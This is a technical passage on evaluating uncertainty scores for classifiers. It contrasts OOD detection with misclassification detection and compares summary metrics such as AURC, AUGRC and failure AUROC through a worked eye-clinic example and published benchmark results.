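The reason is again that a swap would improve the detector. Suppose two small groups of photographs each make up 1% of the familiar data, and the detector flags only the group with the lower ratio. The other group contains a larger share of the foreign photographs, so flagging it instead catches more of them at the same false-alarm rate. OOD AUROC is the detection rate averaged over all false-alarm rates, so the likelihood ratio maximises it too, as Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*.

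Neither density in the ratio involves a label or a classifier, so the best OOD score would stay the same if the clinic retrained its network, redefined its three classes or replaced the network with random guessing. The ratio does depend on which foreign inputs the benchmark contains, and that choice has no effect on the conditional risk of familiar inputs.

To see how much the two ideals can differ, suppose the clinic's photographs come in three kinds and the clinic knows all the relevant frequencies.

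| Kind of photograph | Share of familiar data | Share of foreign data | Likelihood ratio | Chance that a familiar prediction is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 70% | 10% | 0.14 | 2% |
| Faint lesion | 20% | 10% | 0.5 | 40% |
| Hazy | 10% | 80% | 8 | 5% |

Accuracy on familiar patients is 90.1% without rejection. If the clinic can refer 10% of them, the two scores lead to very different referrals:

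- With the likelihood ratio, it refers every hazy photograph. This catches 80% of the foreign inputs, but accuracy on the remaining familiar patients slips to 89.6%, because the classifier was unusually good at hazy photographs.
- With the conditional risk, it refers half of the faint lesions. Familiar accuracy rises to 93.4%, but the clinic catches only 5% of the foreign inputs.

Each score does as well as possible at its own task.

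The same conflict appears in artificial problems where every distribution is known. Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, compared several scores on a three-class problem and found that the best score for detecting foreign inputs was the worst for detecting misclassifications, and vice versa. The likelihood ratio had an OOD AUROC of 0.88, against 0.76 for the conditional risk. On OSCR, which summarises accuracy on the familiar inputs that are kept, the likelihood ratio scored 0.82 and the conditional risk 0.86.

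Paplhám and colleagues used a model that predicts a number rather than a class, and compared two ideal scores, the conditional risk and the likelihood ratio, by rejecting the 20% of inputs that each ranked highest. The conditional risk was highest in a region with noisy targets, while the likelihood ratio was highest where the researchers had made training data scarce. The two rejected sets shared at most about 2% of their inputs. The researchers deliberately put noise and scarcity in different places, so the example shows that such a small overlap is possible, but not that it is typical.

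### The case against the benchmark

Jaeger and colleagues argue that OOD benchmarks don't fit the purpose that OOD papers state. Their argument has three premises:

1. Most work on OOD detection comes with a classifier and training labels, and gives catching that classifier's failures as its main purpose.
2. The same work then tests its methods against the outlier label instead of the failure label.
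3. On such a test, a score gains by ranking familiar inputs as safe, including those that the classifier gets wrong.

They conclude that if there is a classifier whose mistakes matter, researchers should use the record of those mistakes to evaluate the score.

The first premise is about what authors say they want, and Jaeger and colleagues cite six papers to support it. One of them, by Hendrycks and Gimpel, also tested for errors, so the criticism applies less to that paper than to the work that followed.

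The third premise follows from how OOD AUROC counts pairs. If we move the two wrong predictions in score A's list to the top, above the foreign photographs, all seven photographs that the classifier gets wrong come before the eight that it gets right. This is the best possible order for the clinic, but it lowers the OOD AUROC from 1.0 to 0.8, because ten of the 50 pairs now count as mistakes.

Still, a score can rank familiar inputs well and also do well on the benchmark. If the two wrong predictions came just below the foreign photographs, the clinic would do equally well and the OOD AUROC would stay at 1.0. Ranking familiar errors above familiar correct predictions doesn't raise the OOD AUROC, and lowers it only if an error outranks a foreign input. This is a milder fault than favouring bad scores, but it is enough to show that a high OOD detection score does not settle the matter.

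Jaeger and colleagues would keep tests on unknown classes but remove misclassified inputs from known classes, so that a score gains nothing by treating those inputs as safe. They test for these errors separately, because counting them as failures in the same test would make it less focused on unknown classes.

*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) likewise proposes the failure label as the target and calls the task out-of-model-scope detection. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) applies the idea to aircraft that use cameras to land. It counts an input as in scope if the model is acceptably accurate on it, and describes OOD detection as at best a rough proxy for model errors.

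### The case against the methods

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, accept the goal of detecting out-of-distribution inputs but object to the methods. A classifier learns only what it needs to tell its own classes apart, so it may never learn the features that distinguish an out-of-distribution input from those classes.

Some methods measure how far a new input's features lie from those of the training data. Features are the internal numbers from which the network computes its logits. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy, then showed it dogs. The dogs' features almost entirely overlapped with the cats'. The Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input is from the nearest class centre while allowing for the spread of the data, had an OOD AUROC of only 0.537.

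A better distance measure would not have solved this. To find the limit for feature-based methods, the researchers trained a linear classifier to separate familiar from foreign images using their features. A real detector cannot be trained this way because it has no foreign examples in advance. The familiar images came from ImageNet, which has photographs in 1,000 classes, and the foreign ones from ImageNet-OOD, which has other classes. Even with features from a very large model pretrained on internet-scale data, the AUROC stayed below 0.95.

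They also found that the most useful features differ between foreign datasets. Choosing the best features for a given dataset improved detection with the Mahalanobis distance by more than ten percentage points on average, but features chosen for one dataset made detection worse on others. We would expect this if the ideal score is the likelihood ratio, which changes with the foreign distribution.

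Other methods use the logits or the softmax probabilities, and so measure whether the network hesitates between the classes it knows. Li and colleagues show that this can go wrong in both directions:

- Some ImageNet photographs contain several objects, so that more than one label is right. Networks were unusually uncertain about these photographs even though they are familiar, and the AUROC for telling them apart from ImageNet-OOD was only about 0.6.
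- On pictures of striped textures, which are foreign, networks were as confident as on familiar photographs, and detection was no better than chance.

The striped textures and the three-class network were chosen to show a failure, but the average results are also poor. Across 14 networks, thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted more than 60% of foreign ones. A language model that classified how two sentences relate was 96.3% accurate on familiar data, but it accepted more than 90% of the sentence pairs from two other datasets.

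High uncertainty on in-distribution photographs that contain several objects can lower a score's AUROC on the OOD test. It may well raise the accuracy-rejection curve, though, because a classifier is likely to be marked wrong when several labels fit a photograph but only one is accepted as correct.

One can avoid the classifier by modelling the density of familiar data and flagging inputs where it is low, but this uses only the denominator of the likelihood ratio. In an example from Li and colleagues, familiar inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0 and foreign ones a bell curve centred on 2, both with standard deviation 1. A correct model of the familiar data flags inputs far from 0 on either side, which gives an OOD AUROC of 0.86. Moving the model's centre far to the left makes it fit the data very badly, but it then flags the inputs furthest to the right, and the AUROC rises to 0.92. No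 score can do better, because the likelihood ratio, $e^{2x-2}$, also increases from left to right.

Outlier exposure, a common remedy, trains the classifier to be uncertain about foreign images. When Li and colleagues tried this with CIFAR-10, detection improved on most of the benchmarks with unknown classes. However, the classifier became less accurate on familiar images, and its accuracy on altered images of the classes it knew fell by more than 10%. OOD AUROC does not measure this loss, so anyone who looked only at that score would have concluded that the classifier had improved.

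Adding an "anything else" class helped detect foreign inputs only when they were similar to the examples used to train that class. A network trained to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "anything else", could detect bottles and cans as foreign but not hamsters and mice.

Li and colleagues conclude that OOD detection with ordinary classifiers is fundamentally flawed. Their evidence shows that such detectors aren't guaranteed to work and can fail badly, especially on near-OOD inputs, but it doesn't show that they are useless. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the detectors sometimes achieve reasonable benchmark results and that pretraining on many classes generally helps.

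### What the OOD test is good for

Some of the inputs a system receives will belong to none of its classes. *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), a survey, warns that a medical system without OOD detection will misjudge unknown diseases. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues give the example of a skin-lesion classifier that receives pictures of a different skin condition, or of skin with no lesion. Every prediction on such a picture is wrong, and a rejection curve computed on in-distribution data does not measure these errors.

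Suppose the patients in all fifteen photographs arrive on the same day. If the clinic refers five of them, score A removes all five foreign photographs, and accuracy on the remaining ten is 80%. Score B keeps all five foreign photographs, and accuracy is 50%. If the clinic refers ten, accuracy is 60% with score A and 100% with score B. *SCOD* (Franc, Paplham and Prusa, 2024) proves that the best rule for such mixtures uses both the conditional risk and the likelihood ratio.

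How much weight foreign inputs deserve depends on how common they are and how often the classifier fails on familiar ones. Suppose 20 of 1,000 patients have a disease that the classifier never learned, so it gets all 20 wrong. If it is 99.5% accurate on the other 980, it gets about five of them wrong, and foreign inputs account for four out of five errors. At 87% accuracy, roughly that of the retinal classifier that Leibig and colleagues tested, it gets about 127 of the 980 wrong, and foreign inputs account for only 14% of errors. Foreign and familiar inputs produce about the same number of errors when the share of foreign inputs matches the error rate on familiar ones.

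The severity of the errors can shift this balance. Confusing a healthy eye with early disease may mean an unnecessary appointment or a delay until the next check-up, while missing a tumour could be fatal. A clinic might reasonably care more about catching 20 tumours than about avoiding 127 small grading errors.

Sometimes novelty matters even when the prediction is right. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) mentions a definition of OOD detection as finding inputs to which a model "cannot or does not want to generalize". For example, a clinic whose software was approved only for adults would want to flag a child's photograph whether or not the software graded it correctly.

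Changes that leave the list of classes intact are more contentious. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) argues that some of them make the task ill-posed, and that the system should then discard its prediction. A retinal photograph too blurred for any doctor to grade would be an example. But existing detectors are not selective enough to flag only such cases. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) set the thresholds of seven detectors so that each rejected 75% of images from unknown classes. All seven then rejected far more correctly classified images when the images were corrupted or drawn in another style than when they were ordinary photographs.

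The clinic can also calculate OOD AUROC without asking a doctor to grade any photographs, because it only needs to know where each one came from. This convenience makes it tempting to use OOD AUROC in place of the accuracy-rejection curve.

### When one test can stand in for the other

The two tests are nearly equivalent if the classifier makes almost no errors on familiar inputs and every foreign input belongs to an unknown class. The outlier label and the failure label are then the same for almost every input in the mixed test set, so a score that detects the foreign inputs also detects nearly all the failures. It may still rank the few errors on familiar inputs badly.

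The OOD test can also be a fair proxy on familiar data if the classifier is most often wrong on the familiar inputs that look most like the foreign ones. In the example with three kinds of photographs, suppose the clinic retrains its network and the error rate on faint lesions drops from 40% to 3%. The likelihood ratios don't change, but the conditional risk now gives the same order as they do, with hazy photographs first, faint lesions second and clear photographs last. Referring the hazy ones catches 80% of the foreign inputs and gives the highest possible familiar accuracy at that rejection rate, 97.8% instead of 97.5%.

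This agreement is plausible when most errors come from a lack of training examples, because unusual inputs are then harder to classify and more like foreign inputs. It is much less plausible when common inputs are ambiguous, as the faint lesions were before retraining. The choice of foreign data also matters. A benchmark of chest X-rays would be a poor test of how a score ranks hazy and clear retinal images, because any score that separates the X-rays from both achieves perfect detection.

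The clinic could test the proxy by sorting a labelled sample of familiar photographs by OOD score and checking whether the error rate is highest among the most uncertain ones. The same data are enough to plot an accuracy-rejection curve, so a clinic that can run this test doesn't need the proxy.

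## Reducing the curve to a number, and what the number leaves out

A paper that tests twelve uncertainty scores on six datasets would need 72 accuracy-rejection curves, so researchers usually summarize each curve with one number. They use several such numbers, which can rank the same scores differently. Some depend on the classifier's accuracy as well as on the uncertainty score, and the numbers also differ in how much weight they give to confident mistakes.

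### The area under the curve

The simplest summary is the average accuracy over all rejection rates. With $N$ test predictions, and $A_k$ as the accuracy after $k$ rejections, the area under the accuracy-rejection curve (AUARC) and the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) are

$$\text{AUARC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=0}^{N-1} A_k \qquad\qquad \text{AURC} = 1 - \text{AUARC}$$

Higher is better for AUARC and lower is better for AURC. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) uses a third name, AUACC, for the area under the accuracy-coverage curve.

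In the eye clinic's test on ten photographs, the most uncertain and the third most uncertain predictions were wrong. The error rate on the kept predictions is 0.2 with no rejections, 1/9 after one, 1/8 after two and zero after three or more. The AURC is the average of these ten error rates, 0.0436. A perfect ranking would give 0.0311, and a random one would average 0.2.

Franc and colleagues interpret AURC as the expected error rate of a system whose coverage is chosen uniformly at random. Half of the weight in the average therefore goes to systems that reject more than half of their inputs, which is more than most clinics could refer.

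### Taking out the classifier's accuracy

An AURC is hard to interpret without the classifier's accuracy. *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* points out that a value of 0.05 can belong to an ideal score on one classifier and to a random score on another. For a classifier of accuracy $a$, the perfect curve has an error rate of $1 - a/c$ at any coverage $c$ above $a$ and zero below that. On a large test set, its area is

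$$\int_a^1 \left(1 - \frac{a}{c}\right) dc = 1 - a + a\ln a$$

At 70% accuracy this comes to 0.05. A classifier with 95% accuracy and a random score also has an AURC of 0.05.

Excess AURC subtracts the AURC of a perfect ranking from the actual AURC, which gives 0.0436 − 0.0311 = 0.0125 for the ten photographs. A perfect ranking therefore always has an excess AURC of zero, but the value for a random ranking depends on the classifier's accuracy $a$. On a large test set it is $-a\ln a$, which is 0.18 at 80% accuracy and 0.05 at 95%, so a useless score looks better on a more accurate classifier.

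Normalised AURC fixes both ends of the scale:

$$\text{NAURC} = \frac{\text{AURC} - \text{AURC}_{\text{perfect}}}{(1-a) - \text{AURC}_{\text{perfect}}}$$

This ratio is 0 for a perfect ranking, 1 for a random one and above 1 for one that is worse than random. For the clinic's score, it is 0.0125 / 0.1689 = 0.074.

The prediction rejection ratio runs the other way, from 0 for a random ranking to 1 for a perfect one:

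$$\text{PRR} = \frac{\text{AUARC} - \text{AUARC}_{\text{random}}}{\text{AUARC}_{\text{perfect}} - \text{AUARC}_{\text{random}}}$$

In this form it is one minus the normalised AURC, or 0.926 here. Some researchers instead compute it from the number of errors left after rejection, divided by the size of the whole test set. For right-or-wrong predictions, that version equals twice the failure AUROC minus one, or 0.875 here. Readers have to check which version a paper uses.

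### Pairs of predictions and undetected errors

Failure AUROC also doesn't measure the classifier's accuracy, but it is calculated from pairs of predictions instead of by averaging error rates. Each pair has one wrong and one correct prediction, and failure AUROC is the fraction of pairs in which the wrong prediction has the higher uncertainty score. The ten photographs form 16 such pairs, and the score orders 15 of them correctly, so the failure AUROC is 15/16.

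Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, proposed another area, the AUGRC. It averages the error rate $E(r)$ from Chow's relation, which counts the remaining errors as a share of all inputs. They call this share the generalised risk. If $f_i$ is 1 when the prediction at rank $i$ is wrong and 0 when it is correct, counting from the most uncertain, then

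$$\text{AUGRC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=0}^{N-1}\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=k+1}^{N} f_i\right) = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N} i\,f_i$$

For the ten photographs, the generalised risk is 0.2, then 0.1 twice, then zero, so the AUGRC is 0.04. The second form of the equation gives the same result from the ranks of the two errors, (1 + 3)/100.

| Measure | The clinic's score | Perfect score | Random score (average) |
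|---|---|---|---|
| AUARC | 0.956 | 0.969 | 0.8 |
| AURC | 0.0436 | 0.0311 | 0.2 |
| Excess AURC | 0.0125 | 0 | 0.169 |
| Normalised AURC | 0.074 | 0 | 1 |
| Prediction rejection ratio | 0.926 | 1 | 0 |
| Failure AUROC | 0.938 | 1 | 0.5 |
| AUGRC | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.11 |

Traub and colleagues derive a formula that connects AUGRC with failure AUROC and the accuracy $a$:

$$\text{AUGRC} = (1 - \text{failure AUROC})\,a(1-a) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2$$

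The first term comes from imperfect ranking, and the second remains even when the ranking is perfect. For a fixed classifier, $a$ is constant, so AUGRC and failure AUROC put uncertainty scores in the same order.

With the clinic's numbers, however, the formula gives 0.03 instead of 0.04. The formula gives the area under a continuous curve, while the table averages over coverages 1/10, 2/10, ..., 10/10. Kuboyama (2026), in *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?*, joins the points with straight lines, which gives exactly 0.03, and shows that the two methods differ by the error rate divided by $2N$. On 10,000 predictions the gap is tiny, but it can reverse a close comparison between classifiers with different error rates.

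AURC has the same problem. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) joins the points from coverage $1/N$ to 1 and divides the area under them by the width of that range. This would give the ten photographs an AURC of 0.0373 instead of 0.0436. Jaeger and colleagues' published code doesn't divide by the width, and gives 0.0336.

Jaeger and colleagues also found flaws in two earlier programs. One rejected tied predictions one at a time, in arbitrary order. The other set the error rate to zero below the lowest coverage that the score could reach. If a score gives its top value to 30% of the predictions and 5% of those are wrong, this mistake makes the AURC about 0.015 too low. An AURC copied from another paper is therefore a poor baseline unless both results were computed with the same code.

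### Better ranking or fewer errors

Changing the classifier can move these numbers in opposite directions. The table below starts with the ten photographs, then changes whether one prediction is correct while keeping the uncertainty ranking the same.

| Wrong predictions, by uncertainty rank | Accuracy | Failure AUROC | Normalised AURC | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st and 3rd (original) | 80% | 0.94 | 0.07 | 0.044 | 0.04 |
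| 1st, 2nd and 3rd | 70% | 1 | 0 | 0.065 | 0.06 |
| 3rd only | 90% | 0.78 | 0.26 | 0.034 | 0.03 |

The classifier in the second row makes an extra mistake, but the mistake is easy to spot, so its failure AUROC is perfect. The classifier in the third row makes fewer mistakes and has the best AURC, although its one remaining mistake is harder to spot.

Jaeger and colleagues found a real case of this when they compared ConfidNet with Monte Carlo dropout. ConfidNet is an extra network that estimates the probability the classifier assigns to the true class, and it leaves the classifier's predictions unchanged. Monte Carlo dropout runs the classifier repeatedly (50 times in this study), with a different random set of units switched off each time. It averages the softmax outputs and uses the highest average probability as the confidence score. Averaging can also change the predicted class.

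The original ConfidNet paper had reported that ConfidNet was better at ranking errors, and Jaeger and colleagues confirmed this. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, they and Traub and colleagues obtained these results:

| | Accuracy | Failure AUROC | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConfidNet | 73.3% | 0.889 | 0.0727 | 0.0575 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 75.5% | 0.875 | 0.0670 | 0.0531 |

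The system with dropout made about 200 fewer errors on the 9,000 test images, which outweighed ConfidNet's better ranking and gave dropout the better AURC and AUGRC. We can't tell from this comparison which score would do better on the same predictions. ConfidNet trained on top of the dropout system might rank that system's errors better too.

Konuk, Welch and colleagues found a similar result for ovarian tumours in ultrasound images. Their paper, *A framework for assessing joint human-AI systems based on uncertainty estimation*, compared seven ways of training a classifier and estimating its uncertainty. On patients from the same hospitals as the training data, the method with the highest failure AUROC (0.798) also had the worst AURC and the lowest F1 score, which measures how well a classifier finds the tumours of interest without false alarms.

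The right number depends on the decision at hand:

| Decision | Number to use |
|---|---|
| Which score to attach to a classifier that is already in use | Failure AUROC or normalised AURC |
| Which combination of classifier and score to adopt when the referral rate is still open | AURC or AUGRC, over the rates that are possible |
| Whether a system is safe enough at a planned referral rate | The error rate on the kept predictions at that rate |

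None of the normalised numbers is enough to make the last decision. *One Score, Two Decisions* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight small language models on diagnosing rare diseases. For the rarest diseases, the models' first suggestion was right at most 4.6% of the time. If a clinic kept only the most confident 10% of these diagnoses, even a perfect ranking could not raise their accuracy above 46%. One model could not have reached a target of 50% accuracy on that 10%, even though its failure AUROC on these cases was 0.90, which looks excellent.

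### How much a confident error should count

To see how AURC treats a single error, we can follow it through the rejections. The most uncertain prediction is among the kept ones only at the start, when it is one of $N$. The most confident prediction stays until the end, when it is the only one left. An error at rank $i$ therefore adds $w_i/N$ to the AURC, where

$$w_i = \frac{1}{N} + \frac{1}{N-1} + \dots + \frac{1}{N-i+1}$$

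The clinic's two errors have weights of 0.1 and 0.336. An error in the most confident position would have a weight of 2.93. Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2024) show in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* that on very large test sets the weight approaches $-\ln(1-q)$, where $q$ is the fraction of predictions that are more uncertain than the error. For AUGRC, the weight is $q$.

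| Position of the error | Weight in AURC | Weight in AUGRC |
|---|---|---|
| More confident than 50% of predictions | 0.69 | 0.5 |
| More confident than 90% | 2.3 | 0.9 |
| More confident than 99% | 4.6 | 0.99 |
| Most confident of 10,000 | 9.8 | 1 |

The most confident error thus counts 14 times as much as a middling one in AURC, but only twice as much in AUGRC.

Traub and colleagues object to this weighting. They accept the error rate on kept predictions as the right measure once the threshold is fixed, because a patient whose diagnosis the system has accepted wants to know how likely that diagnosis is to be wrong. But they argue that this rate shouldn't be averaged over thresholds. Before anyone has chosen a threshold, the relevant risk is that an input will lead to an undetected error, and calculating that risk has to include inputs the system may reject.

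They also require that a summary should improve if either the accuracy or the ranking improves while the other stays the same. AURC doesn't meet this requirement, as an example with twenty photographs shows:

| | System P | System Q |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong predictions, by uncertainty rank | 1st, 2nd, 3rd and 20th | 5th to 9th |
| Accuracy | 80% | 75% |
| Failure AUROC | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| AURC | 0.195 | 0.106 |
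| AUGRC | 0.065 | 0.088 |

System P is more accurate and has the higher failure AUROC, but its AURC is almost twice as bad. Nearly all of that comes from its most confident error.

Such an error can come from a fault in the test data. Traub and colleagues looked at the most confident errors of two scores on CIFAR-10 and found that the images were ambiguous or mislabelled. With 9,000 test images, one mislabelled image in the most confident position adds about 0.001 to the AURC. The twelve scores that Jaeger and colleagues tested with a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 had AURCs between 0.0052 and 0.0064, so a single bad label can change the AURC almost as much as the choice of score can.

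The choice of summary can change which score ranks first, but rankings by AURC and AUGRC still have a lot in common. Traub and colleagues ranked 13 scores by both measures on six image datasets, resampling each test set 500 times and averaging the ranks. The top three differed between the two measures on five of the six datasets. The differences are smaller in the paper's rankings on the original test sets, where the top three are the same for wildlife photographs, tissue slides and CIFAR-100, and no score moves more than five places on any of the six datasets.

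The argument against AURC is strong for general benchmarks, especially those with noisy labels, but weaker when confident errors are the main concern. If a clinic wanted software to clear only the 10% of patients with the most obviously healthy eyes, system P would clear two patients out of twenty, and its confident mistake would make one of those two diagnoses wrong.

For a fixed classifier, AUGRC ranks uncertainty scores exactly as failure AUROC does, so it adds information only when the classifiers differ.

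Researchers have not agreed on whether to use AURC or AUGRC. Kuboyama uses AUGRC, while Zhou and colleagues describe the objection to AURC but still use it. *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration* (2025) builds on their formula and treats AURC as a training loss that gives confident errors more weight.

Zhou and colleagues also examined how well a small test set estimates the AURC of a whole population. They split large test sets into batches of 8 to 1,024 examples and compared each batch's AURC with that of the full set. The usual estimate is generally slightly biased, but it approached the full-set value as the batches grew. The SELE score, a simpler approximation from earlier work, did not reliably approach that value. The weights are hardest to estimate for the most confident predictions. With 1,000 examples, the typical error in the weight is about 0.03 for a prediction in the middle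 of the ranking and about 0.3 for one more confident than 99% of the others.

### Comparing two scores

A fair comparison has to separate the effect of the score from the effects of the classifier, the test sample and the training run. The following procedure does this:

1. Decide which rejection rates are affordable before looking at any results.
2. Attach both scores to the same trained classifier. If one method changes the predictions, as Monte Carlo dropout does, keep the architecture and training data the same and report accuracy as well.
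3. Tune any settings on separate validation data.
4. Compute the difference between the two scores on the test set, using the same code for both.
5. Draw a new test set of the same size from the original, with replacement, and compute the difference again. Each photograph must keep both of its scores. Repeat this at least 1,000 times, and take the middle 95% of the differences as an interval.
6. Repeat the comparison with several training runs that start from different random seeds.

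Which system scores better can depend on the range of rejection rates. System Q has the better AURC over all rates. But if the clinic can refer at most four of its twenty patients, the relevant range is zero to four rejections, where the average error rate is 0.12 for system P and 0.28 for system Q. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) describes the same kind of disagreement in its experiments, where a method can have a good area because it does well at coverages of 50 to 70% and still be the worse choice at 80%. Konuk and colleagues suggest computing the area only over coverages above 50, 75 or 90%.

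The bootstrap in step 5 is paired, which makes it much more sensitive to differences between scores. For example, two scores might each keep 800 of 1,000 predictions, with 40 errors among those kept by one and 52 among those kept by the other, giving accuracies of 95% and 93.5%. If these results came from separate test sets, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.2 percentage points, too large to tell the scores apart. But if both scores keep the same 36 misclassified photographs, only 20 errors differ, 4 from the first score and 16 from the second. The standard error is then about 0.6 points, and the difference is fairly convincing.

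Traub and colleagues instead applied a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which checks whether one method is consistently ahead of another, to their 500 resampled test sets. But the resamples all come from the same images, and drawing more resamples can make even a trivial difference significant. An interval for the difference doesn't shrink as more resamples are drawn.

Resampling the test set also doesn't measure how much the results vary between training runs. Jaeger and colleagues averaged most of their results over five training runs, but used ten for the tissue slides because those results varied so much. If the ranking of the two scores changes from one run to the next, the evidence doesn't favour either score, however narrow the interval is for a single run.

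Labels are often the most expensive part of the comparison. When two classifiers agree on a photograph, its label cannot affect which is more accurate, but it can affect which has the better AUGRC. For example, two classifiers might make the same predictions for two photographs but rank their uncertainty in opposite orders. If only one prediction is wrong, the classifier that ranked that photograph as more uncertain has the better AUGRC, and we need a label to tell which classifier that is.

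Kuboyama calculated how many labels are needed to be certain which score is better, whatever the remaining labels are. In ten comparisons of confidence scores for image classifiers, each with 10,000 images, this took between 68 and 91% of the labels. Allowing the chosen score to be worse by up to 0.0005 in AUGRC reduced the range to between 50 and 67%. These figures are for complete certainty, so a clinic that accepts a small risk of choosing the slightly worse score may need fewer labels.

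### What happens to the rejected cases

All of these areas leave out what happens after a referral. Doctors make mistakes too, so Konuk and colleagues add up the errors that the classifier makes on the patients it keeps and those that the doctors make on the rest. At coverage $c$, the joint error rate is

$$J(c) = \frac{\text{classifier's errors on kept patients} + \text{doctors' errors on referred patients}}{\text{all patients}}$$

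The classifier's part of this sum is the generalised risk. Referring more patients reduces the joint error rate only while the doctors would be more accurate on those patients than the classifier. An accuracy-rejection curve may keep rising long after further referrals stop reducing the joint error rate.

The researchers tested this with data from 3,652 patients at 20 centres, whose images 66 doctors had assessed. Combining the classifier with doctors gave better results than either alone, but the results got worse beyond a certain number of referrals. The best coverage depended on the method. When a doctor saw only the referred cases, one method did best when the classifier kept 95% of patients, and another when it kept 60%.

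### Rare classes

Overall accuracy can hide poor results for a rare disease, so the reject curves mentioned earlier replace it with precision or recall on the kept predictions. *Precision and Recall Reject Curves* (Fischer and Wollstadt, 2023) tested them on urine samples from 147 patients with adrenal tumours, 45 of which were malignant. Up to a rejection rate of 20%, accuracy and precision behaved similarly, but the recall curve had a different shape. At high rejection rates, accuracy rose while precision and recall fell. Only about 29 patients remain at a rejection rate of 80%, so the right-hand ends of these curves are very uncertain.

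Recall on the kept patients can also make a system look worse than it is. In the earlier example with 1,000 patients, the clinic referred all 30 ill patients the classifier had detected and none of the 20 ill patients it had labelled healthy. Recall on the remaining patients fell from 60% to zero, but no ill patient was worse off, because the 30 went to a doctor. The real problem was the 20 missed patients. The clinic can measure it as the share of all ill patients it would send home, which was 40% both before and after the referrals.

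### Subgroups

The study by Jones and colleagues, in which some groups lost accuracy while the overall curve rose, also shows how much the summary numbers can leave out. The researchers built a "group-agnostic reference" for each classifier. At every threshold, the reference keeps as many correct and as many wrong predictions as the real system, but it picks each kind at random, regardless of group. Its overall curve, AURC, AUGRC and failure AUROC are therefore identical to the real system's.

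A clinic might have a model that is 90% accurate for a majority group of 900 patients and 60% accurate for a minority group of 100. It keeps 700 predictions, of which 660 are correct and 40 are wrong. The reference keeps the same share of correct predictions in both groups, and the same share of wrong ones, so it would keep about 46 correct and 12 wrong predictions for the minority, which is 79% accuracy. The real system might instead keep 40 correct and 20 wrong predictions for the minority, which is 67% accuracy. The overall accuracy is 94.3% in both cases.

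Real systems did substantially worse than the reference for the group with the lowest starting accuracy. Jones and colleagues proved a condition that helps explain this, which applies when both the worst group and the rest start with more than 50% accuracy. A group with four times the error rate of the others can match the reference from the first rejections onwards only if the share of its predictions at the very lowest confidence is also at least four times theirs. This rarely happened in simulations with bell-shaped distributions.

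The clinic can check its own system by computing the reference for each group from the labelled test set, but this is difficult for small groups. With only 60 minority predictions left, the standard error of their accuracy is about six percentage points, so the difference between 67% and 79% is barely large enough to detect.

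## Which scores pass: the evidence from comparisons

Researchers have tested many scores that are more elaborate than the MSP on photographs and medical images, but few were consistently better on familiar data. Deep ensembles, which average several networks, have the highest area under the accuracy-rejection curve in a large 2026 benchmark, but part of their lead probably comes from making fewer mistakes in the first place. Scores designed for OOD detection are usually worse than the MSP at ranking mistakes on familiar data.

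### The scores

Four of the main scores have already come up: the MSP, Monte Carlo dropout (repeated runs with random units switched off), ConfidNet (an extra network that estimates confidence) and the Mahalanobis distance (from the nearest class centre). The comparisons also include these four:

| Score | How it works |
|---|---|
| Entropy | Measures how widely the softmax probabilities are spread, as $-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$. |
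| Maximum logit | Takes the largest logit and skips the softmax. |
| Deep ensemble | Trains several networks from different random starting points and averages their probabilities. |
| Deep Gamblers | Adds an extra output during training, on which the network can hold back part of its "bet". The share it holds back is the uncertainty score. |

Logits of 3, 1 and 0 give a maximum logit of 3 and an entropy of 0.52. With three classes, entropy ranges from 0, for complete certainty, to 1.10, for an even split between them.

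Deep ensembles, like Monte Carlo dropout, can change the predicted class, and Deep Gamblers changes how the classifier is trained. The AURCs of these methods therefore reflect the classifier as well as the uncertainty score.

### The FD-Shifts benchmark

Jaeger and colleagues compared many of these scores in a benchmark called FD-Shifts, which uses six image datasets:

- **iWildCam:** animals photographed by automatic cameras.
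- **BREEDS:** ImageNet photographs grouped into broad categories.
- **CAMELYON:** slides of tissue that may contain cancer.
- **CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100:** small photographs in 10 and 100 classes.
- **SVHN:** digits from house numbers.

The researchers tested each classifier on familiar data and then on up to three kinds of shift. In a sub-class shift, the classes stay the same but the test images come from new varieties or sources, such as another hospital. In a corruption shift, the images are damaged in one of 15 ways, at one of five levels of severity. In a new-class shift, some of the images belong to no class the classifier knows. For this test, the researchers removed the familiar images that the classifier got wrong.

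The comparisons used two types of classifier, small convolutional networks and a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet. The results for the convolutional networks on BREEDS are averages over only two training runs, while the others are averages over at least five.

The table shows AURC multiplied by 1,000 for the convolutional networks on familiar data. Lower is better.

| Familiar data | MSP | Maximum logit | Monte Carlo dropout | ConfidNet | Deep Gamblers |
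|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | 62.3 | 90.2 | 52.6 | 143 | 101 |
| BREEDS | 8.19 | 11.7 | 7.79 | 8.30 | 11.0 |
| CAMELYON | 10.1 | 10.1 | 6.93 | 5.04 | 4.08 |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.2 | 87.6 | 67.0 | 72.7 | 89.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.62 | 6.38 | 5.23 | 5.32 | 5.39 |
| SVHN | 4.85 | 5.49 | 4.75 | 4.81 | 5.68 |

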